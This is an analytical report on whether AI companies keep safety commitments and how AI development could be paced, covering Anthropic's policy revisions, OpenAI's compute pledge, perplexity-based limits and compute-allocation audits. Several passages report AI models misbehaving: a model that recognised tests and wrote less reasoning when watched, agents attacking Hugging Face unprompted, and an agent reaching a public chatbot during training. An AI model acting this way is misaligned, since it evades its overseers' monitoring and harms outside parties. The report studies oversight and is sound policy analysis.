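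By 2026, all three companies allowed rivals' behaviour to affect their own standards. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. Google may consider whether similarly capable public models have weak protections, since its own release would then add less risk. The OpenAI and Google clauses mostly affect whether they release a model, while Anthropic's change affected whether it would keep training one.

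In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. That permits a pause but doesn't require one.

### The Frontier Safety Roadmap

Version 3.0 also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the danger from all of Anthropic's deployed models. Anthropic describes the roadmap's goals as public targets rather than hard commitments and says it will grade its progress openly.

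On 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its safety goals. It had launched a set of "moonshot" research projects and written an internal report on how new data-retention rules could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with more detailed goals for running them.

Both goals count as "honoured" by Anthropic's own account, but they are weak evidence. Anthropic met them within six weeks of publishing the roadmap, so it may have been close to finishing the work already. One goal required only that projects begin, and the other produced a document that outsiders can't read. The detailed goals that followed should be a better test, but the policy log contained no further grades as of 26 May 2026.

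Anthropic issued four versions of the policy in about three months. Under version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from management and helps choose Anthropic's board, can now request outside reviews of Risk Reports and must approve the reviewers. This makes risk assessment more independent, but it isn't an outside audit of the roadmap.

A wording change in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy could affect when its stricter rules apply. Version 3.0 had set a threshold at AI that could compress two years of past progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. On that reading, Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold, since in one survey its engineers had reported being four times as productive with Claude. In version 3.1, Anthropic specified that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, which is harder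 to reach if computing power also limits research. It called the edit a clarification and said it didn't significantly change the policy.

### The case for promises that change

Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, defended early and imperfect commitments in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment states that if a model can do something dangerous, certain safeguards must be in place. Karnofsky argued that waiting until researchers fully understood the risks could take longer than building the dangerous models. He wanted companies to start with rough commitments and improve them through experience, so that governments could later turn the best ones into rules.

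Anthropic's 2024 review supports part of this argument. The company tried to meet a three-month deadline and learned that the pressure made its tests worse. It also learned, from trying to establish a sixfold buffer, that its methods weren't good enough. A company that had waited for a perfect policy might have discovered neither problem. Companies would also have reason to promise less if critics treated every correction as a broken promise.

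The argument is less convincing for the promise to pause. Competition was already intense in 2023, so Anthropic could have known without testing the promise that pausing while rivals kept going would put it at a disadvantage. Adding an exemption for close competition also changes what other people can rely on, whereas moving a test from three months to six changes how a company carries out its promise. An employee, customer or government official who had trusted the original pledge had no way to hold Anthropic to it.

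### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to safety research and announced a "Superalignment" team to do the work.

In May 2024, Fortune reported that OpenAI had never given the team the 20% of compute it had promised. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that the company's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, even though the team's compute use never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman, replying after OpenAI had dissolved the team, agreed that the company had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

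That summer, several US senators asked whether OpenAI still intended to honour the pledge. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, answered that the commitment ran over several years and had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which linked the 20% to the new team's work and described that work as separate from existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer.

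The wording also left the timing open. OpenAI could use little compute in the first year of its four-year pledge and catch up by the final deadline in July 2027, so a shortfall in May 2024 didn't by itself break the promise. Catching up should have become easier over time. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in mid-2023 and reserved 20 of them throughout the four years. If its total stock tripled every year, it would have had 2,700 units by mid-2026, and the promised 20 would have been 0.7% of them.

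Kwon's definition makes the pledge even easier to meet. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new system for monitoring models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If OpenAI counts monitoring as safety work, it may already have used far more compute than it promised in 2023, without giving the extra to research on superintelligence.

The pledge is best described as "revised" in meaning and "untestable" in amount. OpenAI has published neither the total compute it had secured in 2023 nor the amount it has since used for safety. Fortune's sources are good evidence that the original team didn't get the compute it expected.

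### Counting commitments across the industry

Individual cases could give a misleading picture, because people tend to write about broken promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang and colleagues (2025) more systematically examined the 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers drew up criteria for each commitment and scored the companies on their public disclosures.

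The average score was just over 50%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the researchers could count only what it had made public. A company with strong security may prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. The study also can't show how much of a high score is due to the commitments, since some companies would have tested their models anyway. Overall scores are a poor guide to how a company will treat a promise that uses scarce chips, because the top scorer's own superalignment team reportedly went short of compute.

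The nearest comparable figure for the commitments made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 is a count of published policies. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published frameworks. If all twelve were signatories, 60% of signatories had published one.

Besides publishing a policy, signatories of the Seoul commitments agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. METR's count of companies with published policies doesn't test whether they kept this second promise. Anthropic, for example, would be counted both before and after it made its promise to pause depend on its rivals.

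## What limits on pace have AI companies proposed or adopted since 2023?

Since 2023, AI companies have suggested limits on the pace of development but adopted few, and none of the adopted limits restricts growth in training compute. OpenAI raised the idea of limiting that growth in February 2023 but appears never to have given a figure. In 2026, OpenAI paused some training for safety and security work, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. Both companies also proposed industry-wide limits based on model capabilities, but neither specified a first limit.

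A proposal with no number or date contains no specific commitment that could be kept or broken, so the four verdicts apply only to measures that companies took.

| Date | Statement or measure | Number or date attached | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | OpenAI suggests limiting growth in the compute used for new models | None | Nothing to keep |
| May 2023 | OpenAI suggests limiting yearly growth in capability | None | Nothing to keep |
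| July 2026 | Employees ask for tools to pace AI development | None | Nothing to keep |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Two weeks for one kind of training | Untestable |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | None | Untestable |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for limits on the rate of progress | None | Nothing to keep |
| November 2026 | OpenAI proposes shared limits based on perplexity | None | Nothing to keep |
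| November 2026 | Anthropic delays pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Not yet due; original date untestable |
| November 2026 | Anthropic holds back general release of new frontier models | None | Untestable |
| November 2026 | Anthropic waits before using a new model to improve later ones | 14 days | Untestable |

### OpenAI's suggestions of 2023

The first of these statements, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, comes closest to proposing a compute-growth target. In it, OpenAI described how it meant to develop AI systems generally smarter than humans, and said the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute used for creating new models grows. That wording could cover experiments as well as final training runs, which would close one of the largest gaps in a limit that applies only to the biggest run. But OpenAI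 gave no growth factor and no way to tell when a limit was needed.

Three months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested that developers could collectively agree to limit the growth of frontier capability, rather than compute, to a certain rate per year, with a new organisation to back the agreement. A limit on capability would cover gains from better algorithms as well as from extra compute, so a developer couldn't escape it by training more efficiently. It would also need an agreed unit of capability, which OpenAI didn't propose.

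No developer appears to have published a numerical limit in response to either suggestion. The electrical power of OpenAI's computers roughly tripled each year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025. This growth did not break a promise, because OpenAI had said only that developers might one day need a limit and could agree on one.

### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies could be close to automating AI research, that competition discouraged any one company from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow everyone together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

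The signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that the number of signatures later passed 1,300 and that OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter. Sam Altman told an interviewer the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

The letter asks for the ability to slow down later but does not commit any company to doing so. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a comment that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

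### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the next two months. The first pause followed evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity danger. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold and restarted it on 28 August.

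This delay was a real sacrifice, but it didn't settle whether Astra was safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the researchers who tested Astra found that it recognised about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

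The second pause was broader. In September, OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security, according to *People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November post by Altman and Greg Brockman. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot during a training task.

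Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but they don't say how long it lasted or estimate its effect on OpenAI's competitive position. Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's training schedule with the one it would otherwise have followed. They could judge the first pause against OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, which calls for halting further development at the "Critical" level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Critics could therefore have objected if OpenAI had ignored the evidence about Astra. Altman and Brockman name no such trigger for the September pause.

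OpenAI said in a September statement on AI policy that developers should meet certain safety standards even if that slowed the growth of capability. It also asked Congress for mandatory national rules that would evolve with the technology.

### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) made the fullest argument that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being instructed to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet.

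Amodei thinks earlier calls to slow down made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave, so researchers could have done little useful work with the extra time. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes even one or two extra years of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

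Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators to work alongside their staff. Democratic countries and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Last, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. For the second, Amodei did not specify a rate, and he said that some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal. He also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards at once because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

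Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also endorsed the call but seems to have meant something weaker. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him as saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back a release can reduce misuse, but the company can still use the unreleased model to build a stronger one.

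Anthropic told investors in its prospectus, the document it filed before selling shares to the public, that the essay's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the line in his newsletter, thezvi, and thinks securities law now restricts what Anthropic can disclose about its progress.

### Pachocki's limit on prediction error

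The most specific proposal so far for defining a shared limit is to measure progress by how well a model predicts text after pre-training. Jakub Pachocki made it on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post published by OpenAI.

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its log-perplexity depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

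log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the three tokens it read. The values of −ln for these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. A model that was always certain and correct would score 0. Perplexity is *e* raised to this average, or about 2.2 here, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens.

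Developers calculate this on text they kept out of the training data. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own internal computer code. If the company uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the figures correspond to the following probabilities.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token (geometric mean) | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
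| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Model that solved open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Range he expects next | about 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, which he can't yet identify |

The differences look small because they are averaged over a large amount of text, much of which is easy to predict. Pachocki also counts dangerous cybersecurity abilities among those that emerged below 0.8.

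Pachocki argues that pre-training creates most of a model's underlying abilities, while later training and prompting draw them out. If so, log-perplexity should remain informative as ordinary tests become too easy. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely obsolete by GPT-4, and researchers may not yet be testing for the abilities that will appear at a log-perplexity of around 0.70.

Pachocki is also worried about AI speeding up research on pre-training. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year before the model at 0.76 suddenly began to solve important ones. He thinks a similar jump in pre-training research is conceivable as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring probably wouldn't keep up. A limit on log-perplexity would still apply to this kind of progress, whereas a limit on compute would do little to restrain it.

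Under the proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and on a concrete improvement in their ability to understand and monitor AI. None of them would train a model past that limit until the improvement existed, and then they would set another. Lower scores are better, so a limit of 0.72 would permit a model at 0.74 and forbid one at 0.70. Pachocki's example of an improvement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour.

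Pachocki named no such value and no date. He expects new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and wants developers to agree by then on how to test models in that range and challenge the case for their safety. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Reuters found he had also not specified what the monitoring milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it.

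The value chosen would determine whether the limit slowed anyone down. OpenAI's models need to improve by only 0.06 to get from 0.76 to 0.70, less than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed over the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI has an internal model with an even better score. At the recent rate of improvement, a first limit of 0.70 could soon stop a training run, while a much lower limit could have no effect for some time.

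### Can developers compare their scores?

One objection to a shared limit is that the same score can mean different things at different companies. Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. If one tokenizer produces longer tokens, its model makes fewer predictions per page, and each prediction is harder.

Suppose one model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes of text, and another has a log-perplexity of 0.90 with tokens that average five bytes. Dividing each log-perplexity by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token gives the error in bits per byte, which doesn't depend on token length. The first model's error is 0.29 and the second's is 0.26, so the second model predicts the text better even though its log-perplexity is worse.

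Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare but expects developers to solve this if they agree to be open. Microsoft soon provided an encouraging example when it reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said that the two companies use the same tokenizer and that OpenAI had given permission to report a result on its data. He called the access to OpenAI's data a special case and suggested using bits per byte to compare other companies' models.

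Changing the unit wouldn't solve the problem of which text to use. A model trained on a lot of code usually predicts code better than one trained mostly on books, even if the two are equally useful for other work. Pachocki concedes that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 for this reason. InfoCom also reports that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code. But if OpenAI published the code, other developers could train on it and get better scores without building better models.

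Even OpenAI's trend could be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the company may not have corrected for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI progress, suspects the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a little text for the test.

### What a perplexity limit would miss

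The most serious weakness is that log-perplexity measures only pre-training. Step-by-step reasoning doesn't improve a model's score, as Pachocki acknowledges, although it greatly increases what the model can do. GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 despite a similar score. If developers had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's log-perplexity, they could have made most of the next three years' progress without breaking the agreement.

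Pachocki proposes using perplexity together with "other measurements". These are necessary, but they complicate the limit. If reinforcement learning produces a dangerous ability without changing a model's log-perplexity, another test has to detect it, and developers would need to agree on a limit for that test too.

It is also unclear which score is dangerous. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at each score. He thinks the measure is still worth tracking because progress on it has repeatedly brought new abilities. Mowshowitz doubts the relationship is that direct, because many aspects of AI improve together over time. The model at 0.76 may have solved mathematics problems partly for reasons that have little to do with pre-training.

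The lowest possible score is also unknown. No model can reach zero, because text is partly unpredictable. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, moving from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same step removes only 17%. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score. Equal steps between successive limits could therefore allow increasingly large jumps in capability.

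The measure still has some use despite these objections. A METR employee writing in a personal capacity was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing but thought it much better than compute alone, because more efficient use of compute seems to account for much of the recent acceleration. Mowshowitz argues that publishing scores would help even before anyone can compare companies, because outsiders could see how fast each company's models were improving.

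### Two different authorities for setting limits

Amodei and the leaders of OpenAI published further proposals on 30 November, within hours of each other. Both rely on capability thresholds but differ on who should enforce them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. The law would block companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur adds that companies would have to assess risks before training, and that regulators could stop a model, even one meant only for internal use.

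The trigger in this framework is what a model can do, which fits Anthropic's stated preference for capability tests, though Mowshowitz complains that the company hasn't named a specific measure. The METR employee's point about efficiency also supports this choice. However, capability tests are less reliable when a model can recognise them, as Astra often did. They also tend to produce results late, whereas a developer can watch log-perplexity fall during a training run and stop at an agreed value. The two kinds of limit could be used together, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure.

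Altman and Brockman rely on shared industry standards. In OpenAI's post, they propose "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models. Later limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Altman and Brockman want these limits even for AI that shares human values perfectly, because they think people could lose control of something they don't understand.

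The post doesn't connect this aim to the proposed measure. Perplexity is a way to compare models, and Altman and Brockman don't say what score would correspond to human intelligence or to a safe distance above it. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Diario TI says the proposal lacks a first limit, someone to check it, and a consequence for exceeding it. It also contrasts OpenAI's preference for agreement among companies with Amodei's preference for law, although OpenAI had asked for mandatory rules in September.

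Each text also contains a promise to stop altogether in some circumstances. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Outsiders can't test these promises, because both depend on what the company believes. Mowshowitz points out that Amodei doesn't explain how Anthropic would discover it was wrong.

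### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced some measures that applied to Anthropic immediately. The company moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety work isn't far enough along by January. Unlike the pledge to pause that Anthropic weakened in February, the delay doesn't depend on what competitors do.

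Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, the work of making AI act in line with human intentions. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

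WPXI quotes Amodei as arguing that a six-week delay is meaningful because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Converting the delay into an annual growth factor allows a rough comparison with a compute ceiling. If a developer's training compute normally grows fivefold a year, losing six of 52 weeks cuts that year's growth to a factor of 5 raised to the power of 46/52, or about 4.2. To keep growth at 4.2, the developer would have to repeat the delay every year. The real effect on compute is probably smaller, since Anthropic can keep adding chips while it waits and then train faster in January.

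The headlines also overstated how new the announcement was. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | "More than a month" | At least six weeks |
| Dates | "Recently" decided | From November to January |
| Purpose | Protection against theft of the model | Protection against theft, and better alignment |
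| How Anthropic presented it | Among the risks to investors | As a voluntary safety measure |

The two accounts are consistent if they describe the same delay, as Tech Trenches assumes. The prospectus makes Anthropic's version more credible, because the company could face legal action for misleading investors. It also shows that Anthropic decided before November to postpone the run, so the company didn't miss its start date and then call the delay caution. Anthropic could still have had other reasons for postponing, such as a shortage of chips or unfinished research.

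Tech Trenches makes the stronger criticism that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date. There appears to be no public record of a planned November start from before the delay. The months alone also don't show how long the delay is, which could be anywhere from less than five weeks (30 November to 1 January) to 13 weeks (1 November to 31 January). People outside the company won't know when pre-training begins unless Anthropic announces it or lets its evaluators confirm the date.

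The promise is also difficult to break, because only a start before January would clearly violate it. If Anthropic starts in January, it will have kept to its schedule, and if it starts in March, it can say that safety work needed longer. A more testable promise would have named the security and alignment standards the company had to meet, so that an evaluator could check compliance before training began.

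Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is weak evidence that investors thought the delay would cost little. Tech Trenches notes that the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces many funds to buy the shares.

### Waiting to release a model and waiting to use it

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models. Tech Trenches describes a narrower pause, covering some newer models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the pause. Outsiders can easily see when a model is generally released, but not whether the detection tools have improved enough to justify the release.

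Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had earlier delayed Mythos from February to June and had probably lost much of a several-month lead. That delay probably lost Anthropic more sales than the new one will for some time, because Mythos was ready to sell and the next model doesn't exist yet. It may not have slowed Anthropic's research, since the company could still use Mythos internally.

The 14-day wait directly limits internal use. For two weeks after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

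How much time this costs depends on how much better the new model is, because researchers can keep using the old one while they wait:

time lost = length of the wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speed-up)

Here the speed-up is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one.

| Effect of the new model on research speed | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% faster | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 days lost | 8.2 days lost |
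| Twice as fast | 7 days lost | 30 days lost | 45 days lost |

If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every seven weeks and each one made research 10% faster, the 14-day rule would delay it by nine or ten days a year. The rule would matter more if a single model suddenly made research much faster, which is what worries Amodei and Pachocki most. Even then, the 14 days would be useful only if Anthropic used them to test the model and was willing to wait longer when the results were bad.

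Anthropic also decides what the rule covers, because it judges whether a model advances the frontier, when training has ended, and whether a project counts as safety research. Some projects advance both safety and capabilities. A better way to check a model's answers, for example, can reveal dangerous behaviour and give a more accurate score for reinforcement learning. A developer that wanted to keep working could classify much of this research as safety without saying anything obviously false.

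## How could outsiders tell whether a published trajectory is being followed?

Outsiders can see part of the evidence they need. Only a few companies own large numbers of AI chips, and a United Nations (2025) brief lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that governments can verify now or soon. Allocation is harder to verify than the amount, because a data centre looks much the same whether its chips are used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. Several 2026 proposals would therefore have developers publish their own records and let auditors check them.

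Checking compute alone may not be enough, because a company could follow its published compute trajectory exactly while its models' rate of improvement doubled. In the most detailed outside examination of a developer so far, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

### Logging and sorting every job

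In November 2026, Larsen and Dean published a procedure they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. It begins with a log of every job that runs on a developer's chips. Each entry gives the type of chip, the hours used, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log also points to the code and data, and to any AI agent that started the job. For inference jobs, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the text is later used for training. The developer also keeps the text, unless it has agreed with the customer not to.

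The developer then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. The conversion can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer uses 1,000 H100 chips for customers and 1,000 newer chips, each 2.5 times as fast, for research. Research gets half of the compute when counted in chip-hours, but 71% (2,500 out of 3,500) when counted in H100-equivalents. A chip's advantage also varies with the kind of work, so Larsen and Dean want developers to publish the conversion ratios they use.

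Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Any work that makes models more capable counts as capability research, even if it also makes them safer. This includes running experiments, generating and filtering training data, training models, and using AI internally for any of these. The developer also estimates how much of its compute is idle because chips are spare, broken or newly installed.

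Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it moves compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
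| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count customer use that feeds back into training as contributing to capabilities, which brings the company's total to 66% before the change and 20% after.

The company would publish these shares regularly, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe a random sample of about 30 projects that it had not classified as capability research, with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged to capability research, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one such project. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would fall to 45%. The sample would usually expose large misclassifications, provided that the descriptions were honest enough for a reader to recognise them.

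Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, an outside auditor would verify each disclosure. The disclosures would first be part of the safety framework that California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish. Larsen and Dean want to move them as soon as possible to a channel with real legal liability, such as financial reporting, because they think executives who faced liability would check their own company's figures more carefully.

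### How long would a 15% cap delay progress?

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. The term means a very rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do most AI research.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If total compute grows fourfold a year, cutting capability research's share from 64% to 15% leaves its compute about a year behind where it would otherwise have been. This assumes that total compute keeps growing at the same rate, every leading developer obeys the cap, and the speed of research depends only on compute.

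The delay could be shorter for two reasons. Research may slow less than its compute does, because researchers drop their least useful experiments first. In Gan's model, for example, research speed rises only with the square root of compute. The explosion could also be so close that developers don't have to repeat a full year of growth to reach it. The table shows the total research done under each assumption, excluding any speed-up from better AI.

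| When the explosion would come without a cap | Delay if speed is proportional to compute | Delay if speed follows the square root |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year after the cap starts | 11 months | 7 months |
| 2 years after the cap starts | 12 months | 10 months |

A year is a reasonable rough estimate if the explosion is at least two years away, but probably too long if it is closer and research depends less on compute. Larsen and Dean aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use that time to put a more lasting policy in place.

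### Where the count could go wrong

Larsen and Dean don't consider the basic procedure strong enough to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to cheat on a disclosure with no limit attached, but it has a strong reason to cheat on a cap that would make it give up a lead over rivals.

The definition of capability research leaves as much room for favourable labelling as Anthropic's 14-day rule. Compute can also go unlogged if work that helps the company runs on someone else's chips. Larsen and Dean propose that each report explicitly deny both practices, so that a company engaging in either would be making a false statement. Even then, executives could lie, or employees could hide work from them.

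Larsen and Dean think additional audit measures could hold the error to about 6%, even if companies were trying hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 15% for capability research might be using 21%, which is 40% more than the 15% cap allows. An error of that size would hardly matter to someone checking whether the share had fallen from 64%, but it would matter a great deal to a rival deciding whether to keep obeying the same cap.

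### Four ways to set the limit

A disclosure only measures what a company does, so someone still has to choose the limit. In August 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four options for the US government:

- *A temporary pause.* Companies stop improving their most capable models, including internal ones. One way to enforce this is to require them to spend all their compute on serving customers.
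- *Minimum shares.* Companies spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and at least 25% on published safety research. The government adjusts both numbers as measured capability changes.
- *A limit on AI that does AI research.* Companies may use a model for AI research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- *A maximum level of risk.* Independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and the government sets a limit, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

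Lifland and colleagues would introduce these roughly in order, from simplest to most demanding, but would choose either the second or the third, not both.

The minimum shares avoid much of the classification problem. An auditor wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really safety research, because the company would have to publish nearly all the code and results from that 25%. A company that used the allocation to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. But some safety research is dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and the company could use any exception to hide other work.

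The two minimums leave at most 5% for capability research, a third of what Larsen and Dean's cap allows. They also require a clear rule about idle chips. In the example above, 7% of the compute is idle, so a company could not devote 95% of its *total* compute to the two required uses. The shares would have to apply to compute in use.

The largest weakness of a compute limit is that better algorithms can make up for less compute, and adjusting the shares addresses this. Lifland and colleagues suggest measuring progress with a combined index such as Epoch AI's, preferably with some private tests that companies can't train for. If the index rose too fast, the government would raise the minimums. This requires reliable measurements of unreleased models, since a company's best model may exist for months before release.

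The fourth option targets what regulators care about most directly. A company could continue quickly where it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose safer methods even if they were ten times less efficient. But risk estimates are subjective, which makes the rule easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse. The example limit also isn't especially strict, since a risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% over a year.

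None of these regulatory proposals is in force. IFP, a Washington think tank, suggests a more conditional version, in which companies would move resources away from risky automated AI research only after that research had passed a set threshold. An outsider would then have to check both whether the threshold had been passed and whether the resources had moved.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

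METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

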